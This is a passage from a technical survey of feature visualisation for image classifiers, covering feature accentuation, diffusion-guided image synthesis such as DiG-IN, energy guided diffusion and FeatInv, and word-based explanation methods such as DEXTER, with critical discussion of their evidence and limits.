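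Deep layers fail because training a classifier makes them insensitive to many details, such as an object's exact position, so an image can change considerably without changing their activations. The same happens in feature inversion, an older technique that the penalty draws on. Feature inversion synthesises an image whose activations in one layer match those of a given photograph. The result resembles the photograph when the layer is early, but is distorted when it is late.

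For most of their InceptionV1 experiments, the researchers used a fairly early layer called mixed3a, though they say the best choice seems to depend on which layer the target feature is in. In four other convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11, SqueezeNet and ResNet18), they used the layer closest to a quarter of the way through, chose a new λ for each network and kept everything else the same. Judging by the pictures, the method still worked.

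### Crops, noise and waves

Accentuation's use of crops and added noise comes from the MACO method of Fel and colleagues. MACO crops mostly around the centre of the image, but accentuation crops evenly across the whole image because the interesting part of a photograph may be near its edge.

Crop size also affects the result. A small crop enlarges one part of the image, so both the feature detector and the penalty work on fine detail there, and the accentuation is crisper. But if all the crops are small, miniature hallucinations appear all over the picture, because the program is optimising dozens of tiny scenes when the aim is to explain the whole photograph. Mixing crops of all sizes at every step gave the best balance. For class logits, the researchers let the crop box range from 5% to 99% of the image's dimensions. For a single neuron at one position, they raised the minimum to 60%, presumably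 because a small crop would show that neuron an unrelated part of the image.

Noise was optional. A little noise tended to confine the changes to fewer areas, and a lot made the penalty dominate so much that the photograph no longer changed.

The last choice is how to represent the image. As with images built from noise, adjusting pixels directly mostly produced adversarial noise, while adjusting waves (the Fourier parameterisation) produced changes that people could understand. The researchers also tried MACO's rule of fixing the waves' magnitudes, but used the magnitudes from the seed photograph instead of the ImageNet average. The results were slightly noisier and had less contrast. The researchers suspect that the rule constrains the image too much when a penalty is already in place. They recommend the Fourier parameterisation for most uses, though they consider MACO suitable for deeper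 models.

Because so many settings affect the picture, the researchers tested how much it depends on the model's learned weights, using the randomisation test that Adebayo and colleagues devised for saliency maps. They accentuated the same photograph of a junco, a small bird, towards each of the four classes with the highest logits. In the trained model, each accentuation made the bird look more like the intended class. As they randomised more layers, the changes moved towards seemingly arbitrary targets, and eventually the photograph stopped changing.

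Accentuation therefore passes the test, although the last stage is weak evidence. The researchers kept λ at 0.1 throughout, but the sensitive region for λ depends on the model, so the photograph may have stayed unchanged only because 0.1 was too strong a penalty for the randomised network. The intermediate stages are more convincing because the image still changed, but towards the wrong things.

### The school bus problem

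Feature accentuation can change parts of a photograph where the feature was absent, so viewers can be badly wrong when they naturally assume that the changes show where it was present. To demonstrate this, the researchers accentuated the class logits that their iguana photograph inhibited most, one of which was "school bus". The search changed the picture substantially to make it more like a bus. Someone who saw only the result could conclude that something in the original photograph had raised the "school bus" logit, although nothing had.

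A viewer can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that the model found no school bus in a photograph that clearly shows one. If the photograph already shows the feature about as well as an image can, the search has nothing to improve and the picture hardly changes. The amount of change is therefore a poor guide to how much of the feature the photograph contained.

To fix this, the program computes a saliency map for the feature on the photograph and uses it to set the accentuation's opacity at each point, so that changes show only where the original image already excited the feature. The method does not require a particular kind of saliency map, but how the map's values are scaled matters.

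Programs usually scale a heatmap within one image, giving its lowest value 0 and its highest value 1. Every photograph then appears to contain the feature somewhere. *Feature Accentuation* scales the values across many photographs instead. The program pools the map values from a large set of natural images, and the user chooses two percentiles of the pool. If P₁ and P₂ are the values at those percentiles, a map value u becomes

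(u − P₁) / (P₂ − P₁)

with anything at or below P₁ set to 0 (hidden) and anything at or above P₂ set to 1 (fully visible).

Suppose the feature is "banana", and 80% of all values in the pool are at most 1 and 99% are at most 6. Choosing the 80th and 99th percentiles gives P₁ = 1 and P₂ = 6. The table shows what happens to invented map values for three regions in each of three photographs.

| Photograph | Map values | Scaled within the image | Scaled across images |
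|---|---|---|---|
| A stall covered in bananas | 7, 8, 9 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| One banana on a table | 1, 5, 9 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.8, 1 |
| An iguana | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

Scaling within the image gives all three photographs the same mask. It hides part of the banana stall and reveals a third of the iguana, where the search has added bananas. Scaling across images shows the whole stall and hides the iguana completely. It also helps interpret photographs that barely change, because a region that is visible but unchanged already fully contained the feature.

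The mask's quality is limited by that of the saliency map, and as the first section showed, a map that works on one network may work poorly on another. The user also chooses the two percentiles, and a low P₁ lets through more detail that came from the search rather than the photograph. Even with a perfect mask, if accentuation has added both ribbed metal and a wheel to a visible patch of curtain, the viewer still has to work out which of the two the curtain originally resembled.

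### Misclassified photographs and inner channels

An obvious use of feature accentuation is to explain misclassified photographs, where a person cannot see what led the model to its label. Accentuating the wrong class exaggerates whatever in the image counted towards it. In one example, InceptionV1 labelled a photograph of a barber shop a truck. The accentuation suggested that the model had responded to the shop's wrinkled curtain as if it were the side of a truck. In another, the model labelled an archery scene a chainsaw. The arrows' orange tips resembled the saw's handle, and their grey shafts its blade. The researchers used Grad-CAM to make the masks for these pictures.

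Both explanations are plausible, and a heatmap alone would not have suggested them, but they are still interpretations of a picture. One could easily check the first by replacing the wrinkled curtain with a smooth one and seeing whether the truck logit falls.

Unlike class logits, the channels and neurons in the inner layers have no names to tell the viewer what they respond to, so the accentuated photographs have to show both what the feature is and how it appears in the scene. For a convolutional channel, the researchers used its own grid of activations as the saliency map for the mask, so they needed no separate attribution method.

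### From single photographs to a picture of the feature

We can learn what a feature responds to in general by accentuating it in many photographs and looking for what the changes have in common, as with the knot neuron in the first section. This is most useful for features that respond to several unrelated things, such as the GoogLeNet unit that responds to both cats and cars. A search that starts from noise usually ends at an image of a cat, but one that starts from a photograph of a car and must stay close to it would have to exaggerate something about the car.

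The choice of seeds largely determines what such a comparison can reveal. They should excite the feature strongly, to avoid the school bus problem, but they should also differ from one another. The researchers selected for both when they tested whether accentuations help people predict a unit's responses. From the image crops with the 1,000 strongest of about 2.45 million recorded activations, they chose the one whose activations in the unit's layer were least similar to those of the top example. Repeating this step, each time choosing the crop least similar to all those already chosen, would give a varied set.

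Suppose we do this for a channel and get photographs of a zebra, a barcode and a radiator. If the accentuation sharpens parallel dark lines in all of them, the channel probably responds to parallel lines. If it also adds a mane to the zebra but nothing comparable to the other two, the mane may also activate the channel, or it may just be easy for the search to add near a zebra's neck. Accentuating a different channel in the same photographs would help us tell which. If the mane appears there too, it is weak evidence about what the first channel responds to.

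The comparison still can't reveal a meaning of the feature that none of the seeds contains, and it doesn't show how common each meaning is in ordinary photographs unless someone counts. A person also has to decide what the changes have in common, and may see a pattern that isn't there. Since every accentuation raises the feature's response, the set doesn't show what lowers it.

### Sweeps, comparisons between models and newer variants

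Producing a series of images instead of a single one can narrow some of these gaps. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, made 11 versions of each of ten photographs, with predicted responses rising in regular steps from below the original's to above it. A viewer can then see what disappears as the response falls as well as what appears as it rises.

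Each of their features was a weighted sum of a model's activations, fitted to predict how strongly one recording site in a monkey's visual cortex would respond to a photograph. The weights form a direction v, so accentuation can show what the feature responds to. Prince, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting visual population codes with brain-guided feature accentuation*, had already applied the same approach to human brain scans.

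The 2025 study compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. At many sites, the two models predicted responses to new photographs almost equally well, but their accentuated images suggested that their directions were not interchangeable. Images from the adversarially trained model emphasised the outlines of whole faces, while those from the standard model emphasised local texture such as hair and fur. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, extended the comparison to ten models, including vision transformers, and reports that the adversarially trained models again produced more "shape-like" images and the others more "texture-like" ones.

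This is a good argument for accentuation, because comparing prediction scores on ordinary photographs would not have shown the difference. But the texture in the images doesn't prove that the standard models ignore shape.

Adversarially trained models produced recognisable image edits long before feature accentuation existed, so part of the contrast between kinds of model may come from how easily the search finds visible shapes in each.

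Prince and colleagues chose accentuation over methods that rely on a diffusion model because accentuation uses only the model under study and so adds no unrelated priors or biases. That is broadly right, although the crops, the wave representation and λ also affect how the images look.

These settings can differ between programs too. *Horama*, a second library, from serre-lab, has an accentuation function based on the same method, but serre-lab describes only the library's MACO code as an official reproduction of a paper. By default, the accentuation function runs for 1,000 steps and uses six crops per step, all between 20% and 25% of the image. The original researchers used 16 crops of widely varying sizes and found that small crops alone produce tiny hallucinations. The function's listed arguments also don't include a layer for the penalty. Reports of an accentuation should therefore give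 the settings as well as the name of the method.

*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to tackle the same problems for ordinary classifiers. It also combines "where" with "what", but it first uses a saliency method to choose the region that matters and then edits that region, whereas accentuation edits the whole photograph and masks the result afterwards. Choosing the region first keeps the search from adding a bus to the background, but if the saliency method picks the wrong region, the edit can't reveal the right one.

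*FeatInv* (2025) changes the activations instead of the image. It weakens a chosen concept, defined as a set of directions in one layer, and uses a diffusion model to turn both the original and the weakened activations into pictures. Both pictures start from the same random noise, so differences between them come from weakening the concept.

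## How do generative models produce realistic images for a neuron or class?

An image generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. If G is the generator and y the code, a program can search for the code whose picture excites a detector most:

y* = arg max over y of f_v(G(y))

This method adds one stage to activation maximisation. The program works backwards from the response to the pixels, then through the generator G to calculate how each number in its input code should change. The weights of both networks stay fixed. The search can reach only images that G can produce, so if G has learned to produce photographs, the result tends to look like one.

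A code is also much shorter than an image. The generator in the early studies turns 4,096 numbers into a picture of 227 × 227 pixels, or 154,587 values, so small changes to the code can move the picture in at most 4,096 independent directions. In the linear example of the second section, the response rose because every pixel shifted up or down to match the sign of its weight. If such a pattern of shifts is unrelated to the generator's directions, the search can reproduce only about √(4,096/154,587) ≈ 0.16 of the pattern's length. Changes to an ear or a flower should lose much less of their length, because the generator learned to draw such things.

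### Generators before diffusion models

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used generators that two of them had already published. Each generator learned to reconstruct photographs from their activations in one layer of CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier. Training rewarded it for matching the photograph's pixels, matching its activations in an inner layer of CaffeNet, and producing images that a second network could not distinguish from photographs.

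To visualise a neuron, the researchers maximised f_v(G(y)) − λ‖y‖ with λ = 0.005, which slightly favours codes with small values. They also kept each number in the code between zero and an upper limit based on its spread across real photographs, which improved the pictures considerably.

The choice of layer made a large difference. Codes from convolutional layers produced pictures full of repeated fragments, while codes from fc6, a later layer in which every neuron receives input from the whole image, produced coherent objects. The researchers suspect this is because each number in a convolutional code controls only a small area, so the search has to adjust every area separately and nothing determines whether the picture should contain one robin or four.

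In their own comparison, their pictures were the most lifelike of the time. But quality fell when they used the same generator on GoogLeNet, and fell further on a 50-layer ResNet, whose architecture is less like CaffeNet's. They could not tell whether this was due to the difference in architecture or to the gradient weakening as it passed through a deeper network. They also found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated its neuron and how recognisable it was.

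Many generated pictures showed only part of an object, such as dog fur without a dog. To test whether the method caused this, Nguyen and colleagues took five of the affected classes, including "school bus", and moved the photographs that showed the whole object in a standard view into five new classes. They trained a new classifier on all 1,005 classes. The pictures generated for the new classes showed an entire bus with wheels and windows and a terrier standing on its feet, while those for the original five classes, which kept the remaining photographs, still showed partial views. Standard views made up only 2% of the original school bus photographs. The partial pictures therefore seem to reflect the training photographs.

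Repeated searches for one neuron still tended to end at nearly the same picture. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, they always gave a close-up of a few flowers on a green background. This resembled the nine training photographs that excited the neuron most, but random photographs of the class were far more varied. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, addressed this with a search rule that has three parts:

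new y = y + ε₁ · (R(y) − y) + ε₂ · ∂ log p(c | G(y))/∂y + noise

- R is a denoiser for codes. It moves an unusual code towards more common ones, so the first term pulls the picture towards a generic photograph of anything at all.
- p(c | G(y)) is the probability that the classifier gives to class c, so the second term pulls the picture towards that class.
- The noise moves the search to different places and so encourages variety.

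The difference R(y) − y works because, for a well-trained denoiser, it points toward more probable codes. Diffusion models depend on the same relation. The version that gave the best pictures computed R without a separate network, by generating a picture from the code with G and taking the picture's fc6 activations as the denoised code. A large ε₁ made the pictures generic instead of typical of the class. If we drop the first term and the noise and search over pixels instead of codes, the rule becomes plain gradient ascent, which gives the noise-like images of the second section.

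The rule also works for inner neurons. Earlier research had labelled neuron 196 in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer a face detector. Nguyen and colleagues generated images for it that showed dog faces and several types of human face, but also things that barely resemble a face, such as the windows of a house and a patch of green above a flesh-coloured area. A single picture of a face would have suggested that the neuron responds to a much narrower range of images.

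Neuroscientists have used such generators too. They can't compute gradients through a brain, so they use a search that needs only a score for each picture. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, macaque monkeys looked at batches of generated pictures while electrodes recorded from their visual cortex. Each picture's score was the firing rate in a chosen electrode signal, and an optimiser used the scores to propose codes for the next batch. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* describes a similar search with a generator trained to invert CaffeNet's fc6 layer.

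### Optimising through the whole diffusion process

Some rules for sampling from a diffusion model add fresh random noise at each step. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, treat the entire process as a single generator by using DDIM, a sampling rule that adds none. Their diffusion model, Stable Diffusion, works on a compressed version of the image called a latent, and a decoder D turns the finished latent into pixels. Sampling starts from random static z_T and ends at the noise-free latent z_0. Each step computes

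z_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · (z_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε) / √α_t + √(1 − α_{t−1}) · ε

Here ε is the noise that the denoising network predicts in z_t. The number α_t sets how much of the picture is present at step t, and it rises from near 0 in the initial static to near 1 at the end. The fraction is the current guess of the finished latent. The rest of the formula mixes this guess with a smaller amount of the same predicted noise.

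Suppose one entry of z_t is 1, the predicted noise there is 0.5, α_t is 0.36 and α_{t−1} is 0.64. The guess for the noise-free value is (1 − 0.8 × 0.5)/0.6 = 1, and the entry becomes 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. The same inputs always give the same result, so the finished picture depends only on the starting noise and the text. A program can therefore calculate how a small change in either would affect the neuron.

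The search adjusts three sets of numbers:

- the starting latent z_T;
- the encoded prompt C_t, with a separate copy for every step;
- the encoded empty prompt ∅_t, also with a copy for every step.

The empty prompt is the input for the text-free noise prediction that the first section described. All the copies start out equal, but the search can change each one separately. Writing f_v for the detector, the objective is

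max over z_T, C_1 … C_T, ∅_1 … ∅_T of f_v(D(z_0(z_T, C_1 … C_T, ∅_1 … ∅_T)))

Augustin and colleagues apply the method to neurons in the last layer before the class logits. The encoded prompts can move to values that no sentence would produce, so the result is a picture rather than a readable description. Other methods search for such descriptions directly. The framework also works with other scores in place of f_v, for example to maximise the gap between two classifiers' confidence in a class or to edit a photograph until its label changes.

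Memory is the main practical obstacle. Backpropagation uses the activations from the forward pass, which here includes a large denoising network run at every step. DDIM needs at least 20 steps for a good picture, so the activations do not all fit on a graphics processor. With gradient checkpointing, the program stores only a few intermediate results, such as the latent at each step. During the backward pass, it recomputes the activations for one step, uses them, and discards them before moving to the previous step. The gradient is still exact, but the calculation takes longer. When the researchers compared classifiers, they used 25 denoising steps and 15 rounds of optimisation, so each picture took 375 denoising steps forwards, another 375 for recomputation, and 375 backwards.

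In principle, the search could still produce invisible patterns that excite the neuron. Augustin and colleagues found that the diffusion model mostly prevented this, and that random crops with added noise helped further, much as they do in MACO and feature accentuation.

### The first prompt and the four water neurons

The search runs for only a few rounds, so it needs to start from a prompt that already suits the neuron. The program finds one without anyone having to inspect images or write prompts. It gives the five training images that activate the neuron most to CogAgent, a model that answers questions about images in text, and CogAgent lists the most important objects in them. For each object, Stable Diffusion makes eight pictures from the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the object's name. The prompt whose pictures activate the neuron most on average becomes the starting point.

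The optimisation adds detail that an object's name lacks. In SE-ResNet-D 152, an ImageNet classifier, the researchers found four neurons that responded to water. For two of them, the best name on the list was "water", yet ordinary generated pictures of water activated them only weakly. The optimised pictures showed a different kind of water for each neuron. Neurons 319, 373, 494 and 798 had average activations of 18.0, 17.6, 18.2 and 12.7 on their own pictures, while the other three neurons averaged at most 2.7 on each set. The optimised pictures also distinguished neurons in other similar groups. Among the "leaf" neurons, one responded to yellow leaves on the ground, another to withered leaves and another to green leaves in bushes.

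These numbers are good evidence that the four neurons are not duplicates, although a list of object names would have made them look like duplicates. The numbers are weaker evidence of how the neurons differ, because people judged the kinds of water from a few pictures, and the pictures for two neurons may also differ in colour, lighting or viewpoint. Sorting real photographs of water by kind and recording all four neurons' responses would test this directly.

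The method also aims to show one concept per neuron. It starts from the name of a single object, so for a neuron that responds to both burritos and dogs, it would probably produce images of whichever scored higher at the start. The search may also miss anything Stable Diffusion cannot draw, and the images for one neuron had the malformed hands and feet that Stable Diffusion is known for.

### Guidance during sampling

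Augustin and colleagues generate a complete image, measure the response and start again with better inputs. Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images*, correct the image while the diffusion model is generating it, so a single run is enough. They developed the method for neuroscience, using networks that predict from an image how strongly individual neurons will fire in V4, a region in the middle of the macaque's visual system. Each predicted response serves as f_v, and the method would work equally well with a unit in a classifier.

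At every step, the program performs four operations:

1. It predicts the noise ε in the current noisy image x_t.
2. It uses ε to estimate the finished image x̂, with the same fraction as in the DDIM formula.
3. It calculates the gradient of f_v(x̂) with respect to x_t and rescales it to length 1, which gives g.
4. It replaces ε with ε − s · g and carries out the usual denoising step.

The sampler removes the predicted noise from the image, so subtracting g from the prediction leaves more of g in the image and raises the response. The number s sets how strongly g affects the image.

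The estimate x̂ lets researchers use a model trained only on clean images. An older technique, classifier guidance, applied the classifier to the noisy image itself, so it needed a classifier trained on noisy images. For a model of monkey neurons, this would require new experiments in which the animals looked at noisy pictures. Early in the process, x̂ is a guess made from an image that is almost all noise, so the first nudges are based on little information about the final picture.

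Pierzchlewicz and colleagues tested whether the pictures excite only the model that guided their generation. They used two model architectures to predict the responses of the same 1,244 neurons. The Gaussian model takes features from an adversarially trained ResNet50 and uses those at one fixed position for each neuron. The Attention model learned its features from the recordings, and the position it uses can shift with the image. For each architecture, they trained two groups of five models, then used one group to generate pictures and the other to predict the neurons' responses to them. The table gives the averages for 90 neurons.

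| Model that guided the picture | Model that measured the response | Gradient ascent on pixels | Energy guided diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Gaussian | 11.43 | 11.76 |
| Gaussian | Attention | 5.51 | 6.53 |
| Attention | Attention | 7.59 | 10.56 |
| Attention | Gaussian | 4.42 | 5.50 |

The difference in the first row may be due to chance, but the others are statistically significant. When the two architectures differed, the diffusion images produced responses 19% and 24% higher than those from gradient ascent. The diffusion model seems to exclude some patterns that excite one architecture but have little effect on another. However, the gradient ascent method was fairly basic. It blurred the gradient at each of 1,000 steps, which is closer to the early remedies for noise than to MACO.

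Much of the predicted response still depends on which model guided the picture. On the Attention model, diffusion pictures made with the Gaussian model reached 6.53, or 62% of the 10.56 reached by pictures made with the Attention model itself. When the Attention model's pictures were tested on the Gaussian model, the figure was 47%. Both models predict the same neurons, so at least one must be wrong about part of what excites them. All these values are predictions, and only recordings from monkeys viewing the pictures could show which model is more accurate.

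The strength s controls the trade-off between a natural picture and a strong response. With s = 1 the image stays close to an ordinary photograph, and raising s to 2, 5 or 10 increases the predicted response. For the comparison above, the researchers tried a range of values and used 10 with the Gaussian model and 5 with the Attention model. Several strengths are worth checking for each neuron, since a detail that appears only at high values may be one the diffusion model would rarely generate without guidance.

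The method was also faster, taking an average of 46 seconds per picture on a consumer graphics processor, compared with 219 seconds for gradient ascent. Speed matters in experiments on living animals because researchers need to show the pictures before the recording from a neuron becomes unstable.

### Sampling images that share a feature map

The methods so far look for images that raise a response. *FeatInv* instead uses feature inversion to look for natural-looking images with the same activations as a given photograph. It takes these activations from the last layer of the vision model that still records positions. In ResNet50, they form a feature map, a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 channels. A diffusion model, guided by this map, turns random noise into an image. Different noise gives different images from the same map.

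A ready-made diffusion model accepts text but not feature maps, so the method trains an add-on called a ControlNet. The add-on contains copies of blocks from the diffusion model and adds their outputs to those of the original blocks, whose weights stay fixed. The connecting layers start at zero, so at first the add-on changes nothing. A small network converts the feature map to the size the add-on needs. For ResNet50, it enlarges the 7 × 7 grid to 32 × 32 and then reduces 2,048 channels to 320. During training, the diffusion model receives a noisy ImageNet photograph together with that photograph's feature map and must predict the noise. The text prompt asks only for a high-quality image.

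Training does not directly test whether a finished picture has the right feature map, so the researchers measured this afterwards. They reconstructed 10,000 photographs, ten from each ImageNet class, and passed the results back through the model. Cosine similarity, which is at most 1, compares the feature maps of the photograph and its reconstruction position by position. The next column gives the share of reconstructions that received the same top label as the original photograph. For comparison, the researchers trained versions that received only the feature map's average over all positions.

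| Model | Cosine similarity, full map / average | Same top label, full map / average | FID, full map / average (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.40 / 0.09 | 63% / 22% | 12.3 / 26.4 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 / 0.18 | 76% / 18% | 7.1 / 31.0 |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 / 0.14 | 81% / 23% | 11.6 / 36.2 |

The full map gives clearly better reconstructions than the average, which discards the layout. The original image's top label was among the reconstruction's top five in 87% of cases for ResNet50 and about 95% for the other two models. But a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 is far from a match. For ResNet50, more than a third of the reconstructions received a different top label, so they differ from the originals in ways that change the classifier's output.

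The share of matching labels is also a weak test of whether the pictures are specific to one model. The researchers gave each set of reconstructions to all three classifiers. ResNet50 gave the same top label as it gave the original photograph for 63% of the pictures made from its own feature maps, but for 77% of those made from SwinV2's. This is probably because SwinV2's maps contain more detail about the photograph, so the pictures resemble it more closely and any good classifier will label them the same. A text prompt alone can also do well on this kind of test. When the same diffusion model received only the name of a class and its broader category, ResNet50 labelled 68% of the pictures correctly.

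Reconstructions from ResNet50 usually kept the type of object and its place in the scene but changed its colours and textures. Those from ConvNeXt and from SwinV2, a vision transformer, also kept many of the colours and textures. *FeatInv* attributes most of this difference to the models' feature spaces. That is plausible, although the models also take images of different sizes, up to 384 pixels a side compared with 224 for ResNet50.

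### Making a concept visible by weakening it

As the previous section described, this tool can also weaken a concept in the feature map and show how the picture changes. The program first splits the activations φ into parts, φ = φ₁ + φ₂ + …, where each part belongs to one concept. It then keeps a quarter of the chosen part and leaves the others alone:

φ′ = φ − 0.75 · φ_c

The program measures how much each pixel's colour differs between the pictures for φ and φ′, repeats this for five different starts, and takes the median difference at each pixel. The median removes changes that appear in only one or two of the pairs. The resulting map has full image resolution, whereas a heatmap drawn directly from the feature map would be a blurred enlargement of a coarse grid. Comparing the two pictures also shows what changed.

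For the indigo bunting, a blue songbird, changing one ConvNeXt concept altered the sky and background, changing a second altered the bird's head and breast, and changing a third altered branches and leaves. These are four example photographs of one class, so they illustrate the technique but don't establish how often it works. Weakening a concept gave better results than strengthening it. The researchers suspect this is because stronger activations exceed anything the add-on received in training.

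A weakened map may have the same problem to a lesser degree, since perhaps no real image would produce it. A related experiment suggests this can happen. When the researchers blended the maps of two photographs, the reconstructions usually matched the blend worst when each photograph contributed half. *FeatInv* recommends developing a check to detect maps outside the add-on's range. Until then, users can at least pass the second picture through the model and see whether the chosen concept became weaker.

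### Cost and purpose

| | DiG-IN | Energy guided diffusion | FeatInv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training | None | None | 45–60 hours on two graphics processors for each model and layer |
| Work for one picture | Repeated full runs, each with a gradient through every step | One run, with a gradient at each step; 46 seconds | One run without gradients; about 4 seconds |
| Starting information | Names of objects in the top training images | None beyond the detector | The feature map of a photograph |
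| Result | Images that strongly excite a neuron | Images that strongly excite a neuron, with adjustable naturalness | Varied images with roughly the same feature map |

The times come from different graphics processors, so the comparison is rough. Energy guided diffusion could make roughly 7,000 to 9,000 images in the time needed to train one FeatInv add-on. That training time is therefore hard to justify for studying a few neurons, but easier to justify for a long study of one layer.

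For finding the image that produces the strongest response, the choice between DiG-IN and energy guided diffusion is mainly between precision and speed. DiG-IN calculates its gradient from the finished image and can keep improving it, while energy guided diffusion generates the image in a single pass, using gradients calculated from estimates of the finished image. Generating several images from different random noise and keeping the one with the highest response reduces this disadvantage. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues kept the best of three.

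Neither method directly shows what a neuron doesn't respond to, but FeatInv can help. Suppose reconstructions from a photograph of a yellow taxi show yellow, blue and white taxis, and their feature maps all closely match the original's. Then the layer contains little information about the taxi's colour, and no neuron or direction in it can depend much on that colour in this scene. This doesn't follow if the maps match only roughly, as most of the measured ones did, because the remaining difference may encode the colour. The test therefore requires making many reconstructions and keeping only those with the closest matches.

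Even a perfect set would be too narrow to show what a single neuron responds to. Images with the same feature map have the same value of f_v for every direction v in the layer, but images with different maps can also share the value for one particular v. A neuron that responds to wheels may respond equally to a taxi and a pram, even though the layer's other activations clearly differ between them.

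## Can the explanation of a feature or class be put into words?

Someone still has to decide what a set of synthetic images has in common, and two people may decide differently. Since diffusion models can generate images from text prompts, a program could instead search for the prompt whose images activate a detector most strongly, and give that prompt as the explanation. But gradient ascent is hard to use for this search, because it works by making small changes and a word can't be changed slightly.

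### A prompt that nobody can read

*Diffexplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by searching over numbers instead of words. A text encoder first replaces each word with a list of numbers, its embedding. DiffExplainer adjusts an embedding directly until the resulting pictures raise a class's probability or a neuron's activation. In the simplest version, this embedding is the whole prompt. A user can also put fixed words in front of it, such as "a texture of" or "a shape of", to examine one kind of property.

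Augustin and colleagues adjusted the starting noise along with the prompt, so each search ended in one picture. DiffExplainer draws new noise at every step, so the finished embedding has to work with any noise and describes many possible pictures.

For the "bee" class of CaffeNet, the pictures showed flowers and no bee, which Pennisi and colleagues interpret as a hint of bias. They also sorted features automatically into core and spurious. A segmentation model marks the pixels that belong to the named object, and a feature counts as spurious if the object fills too little of the pictures. They compared the results with Salient ImageNet, a dataset in which people labelled the five leading features of each class. The method and the human labels agreed more than 80% of the time for animal classes whose five features were all core or all spurious, but only about 50% of the time for classes with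 a mixture. The researchers blame the human labels, though their own method could equally be at fault.

A reader learns nothing from the embedding itself, because it need not match any word. In a short final experiment, the researchers restricted the search to the encoder's vocabulary. For "bee" in an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the search returned "a picture of flower cluster".

### How DEXTER finds real words

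Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, turned that experiment into a full method. Their prompt is a sentence with blanks, such as "a picture of a … with … and …", and BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, completes it. Each round of the search has seven steps:

1. The program puts a list of 768 adjustable numbers in front of the sentence. The search changes nothing else.
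2. For every blank, BERT gives a score to each of the 30,522 entries in its vocabulary.
3. A procedure called Gumbel-softmax chooses one entry per blank.
4. A fixed table translates the chosen words into the vocabulary of CLIP, whose text encoder Stable Diffusion uses.
5. Stable Diffusion draws one image in four denoising steps.
6. The classifier processes the image. The loss is −log p for a class with probability p, or minus the activation for an inner neuron.
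7. The program works backwards through all of these stages and adjusts the 768 numbers to lower the loss.

Gumbel-softmax is needed because taking the word with the highest score gives a gradient of zero almost everywhere, since a small change in the scores has no effect until a different word scores highest. Gumbel-softmax instead adds random noise to the scores before choosing. The forward pass uses the single chosen word, while the backward pass replaces the hard choice with smooth probabilities. If the only candidates are "dog", with a score of 2.0, and "snow", with 1.8, the noise makes "dog" win about 55% of the time and "snow" about 45%. The search therefore tries both, and a slight rise in the score for "snow" makes it slightly more likely to be chosen.

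BERT and CLIP share only part of their vocabularies. If BERT outputs a word that CLIP lacks, the table returns zeros, and Stable Diffusion receives a meaningless input. The resulting pictures rarely activate the target, so the search learns to avoid these words.

### Why the search needed a second loss

In early trials, the classifier's gradient was too small by the time it reached the 768 numbers. It had to pass back through the classifier, the diffusion model, CLIP's encoder and BERT, and the search was slow or did not converge at all. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore added an easier task with a shorter path. For each blank, the program remembers the word that has given the lowest classifier loss so far, and rewards BERT for predicting that word again:

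L = Σ_k l_act(n_k) − Σ_i log s_i

The first sum is the classifier loss from step 6, taken over the target neurons. In the second sum, s_i is the probability that BERT assigns to the remembered word for blank i. The gradient of the second sum passes only through BERT.

A word could produce a picture with a low loss by chance, so the program compares words by their average loss over all the rounds in which BERT chose them. The first time BERT chooses a word, the average contains only one picture, so averaging doesn't reduce the effect of chance.

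The researchers tested the second loss on 30 ImageNet classes. After each search, Stable Diffusion generated 100 images from the final words. The score in the table is the number of those images that the classifier assigned to the target class.

| Prompt | Classifier loss only | With the word-prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 23.73 | 43.93 |
| Several words | 11.83 | 75.43 |

Extra blanks helped a great deal when the second loss was used, but made the result worse without it, presumably because several random choices then shared one weak signal. The class's name alone scored 64.73. Scores vary widely between classes, with a standard deviation of 23 even for the best version.

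Words can also score highly without being informative. In one search for "patio", the remembered word moved from "head" through "tree", "window", "house", "courtyard" and "terrace" to "patio". The classifier will recognise most pictures of patios, but the word "patio" doesn't show which part of a patio the classifier responds to. The words in the later blanks are more likely to show this.

### From pictures to a written report

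DEXTER describes a class in full sentences. It first collects 50 generated images that the classifier assigns to that class, and GPT-4o mini writes a one-sentence caption for each. A second instance of the same model receives the captions and the class name, writes a report on what the classifier appears to use, and must end by declaring the class biased or unbiased. This second instance has no access to the images or the classifier, so the report cannot include anything the captions omit.

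Carnemolla and colleagues tested the reports on classifiers with a known bias. They trained two versions of a ResNet18 on FairFaces, a set of labelled face photographs, to distinguish people aged 20–29 from people aged 50–59. One version's training data had equal numbers of men and women, while the other's had too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one.

Both reports on the biased classifier mention the gender imbalance, and neither report on the balanced classifier mentions one. This is encouraging, but it covers only four reports and one kind of bias. The imbalance is also far from prominent. For the younger group it comes last, as a "slight focus", after supposed biases in skin tone and facial features, neither of which the researchers had planted. The caption instructions cover a person's ethnicity and age but not gender, which may explain the emphasis on skin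 tone.

DEXTER's published scores are high. Its reports had an average similarity of 0.90 to reports the researchers made by applying the same captioning procedure to the training photographs. One hundred online workers rated DEXTER's reports 4.01 out of 5 on average, and GPT-4 rated them 4.48.

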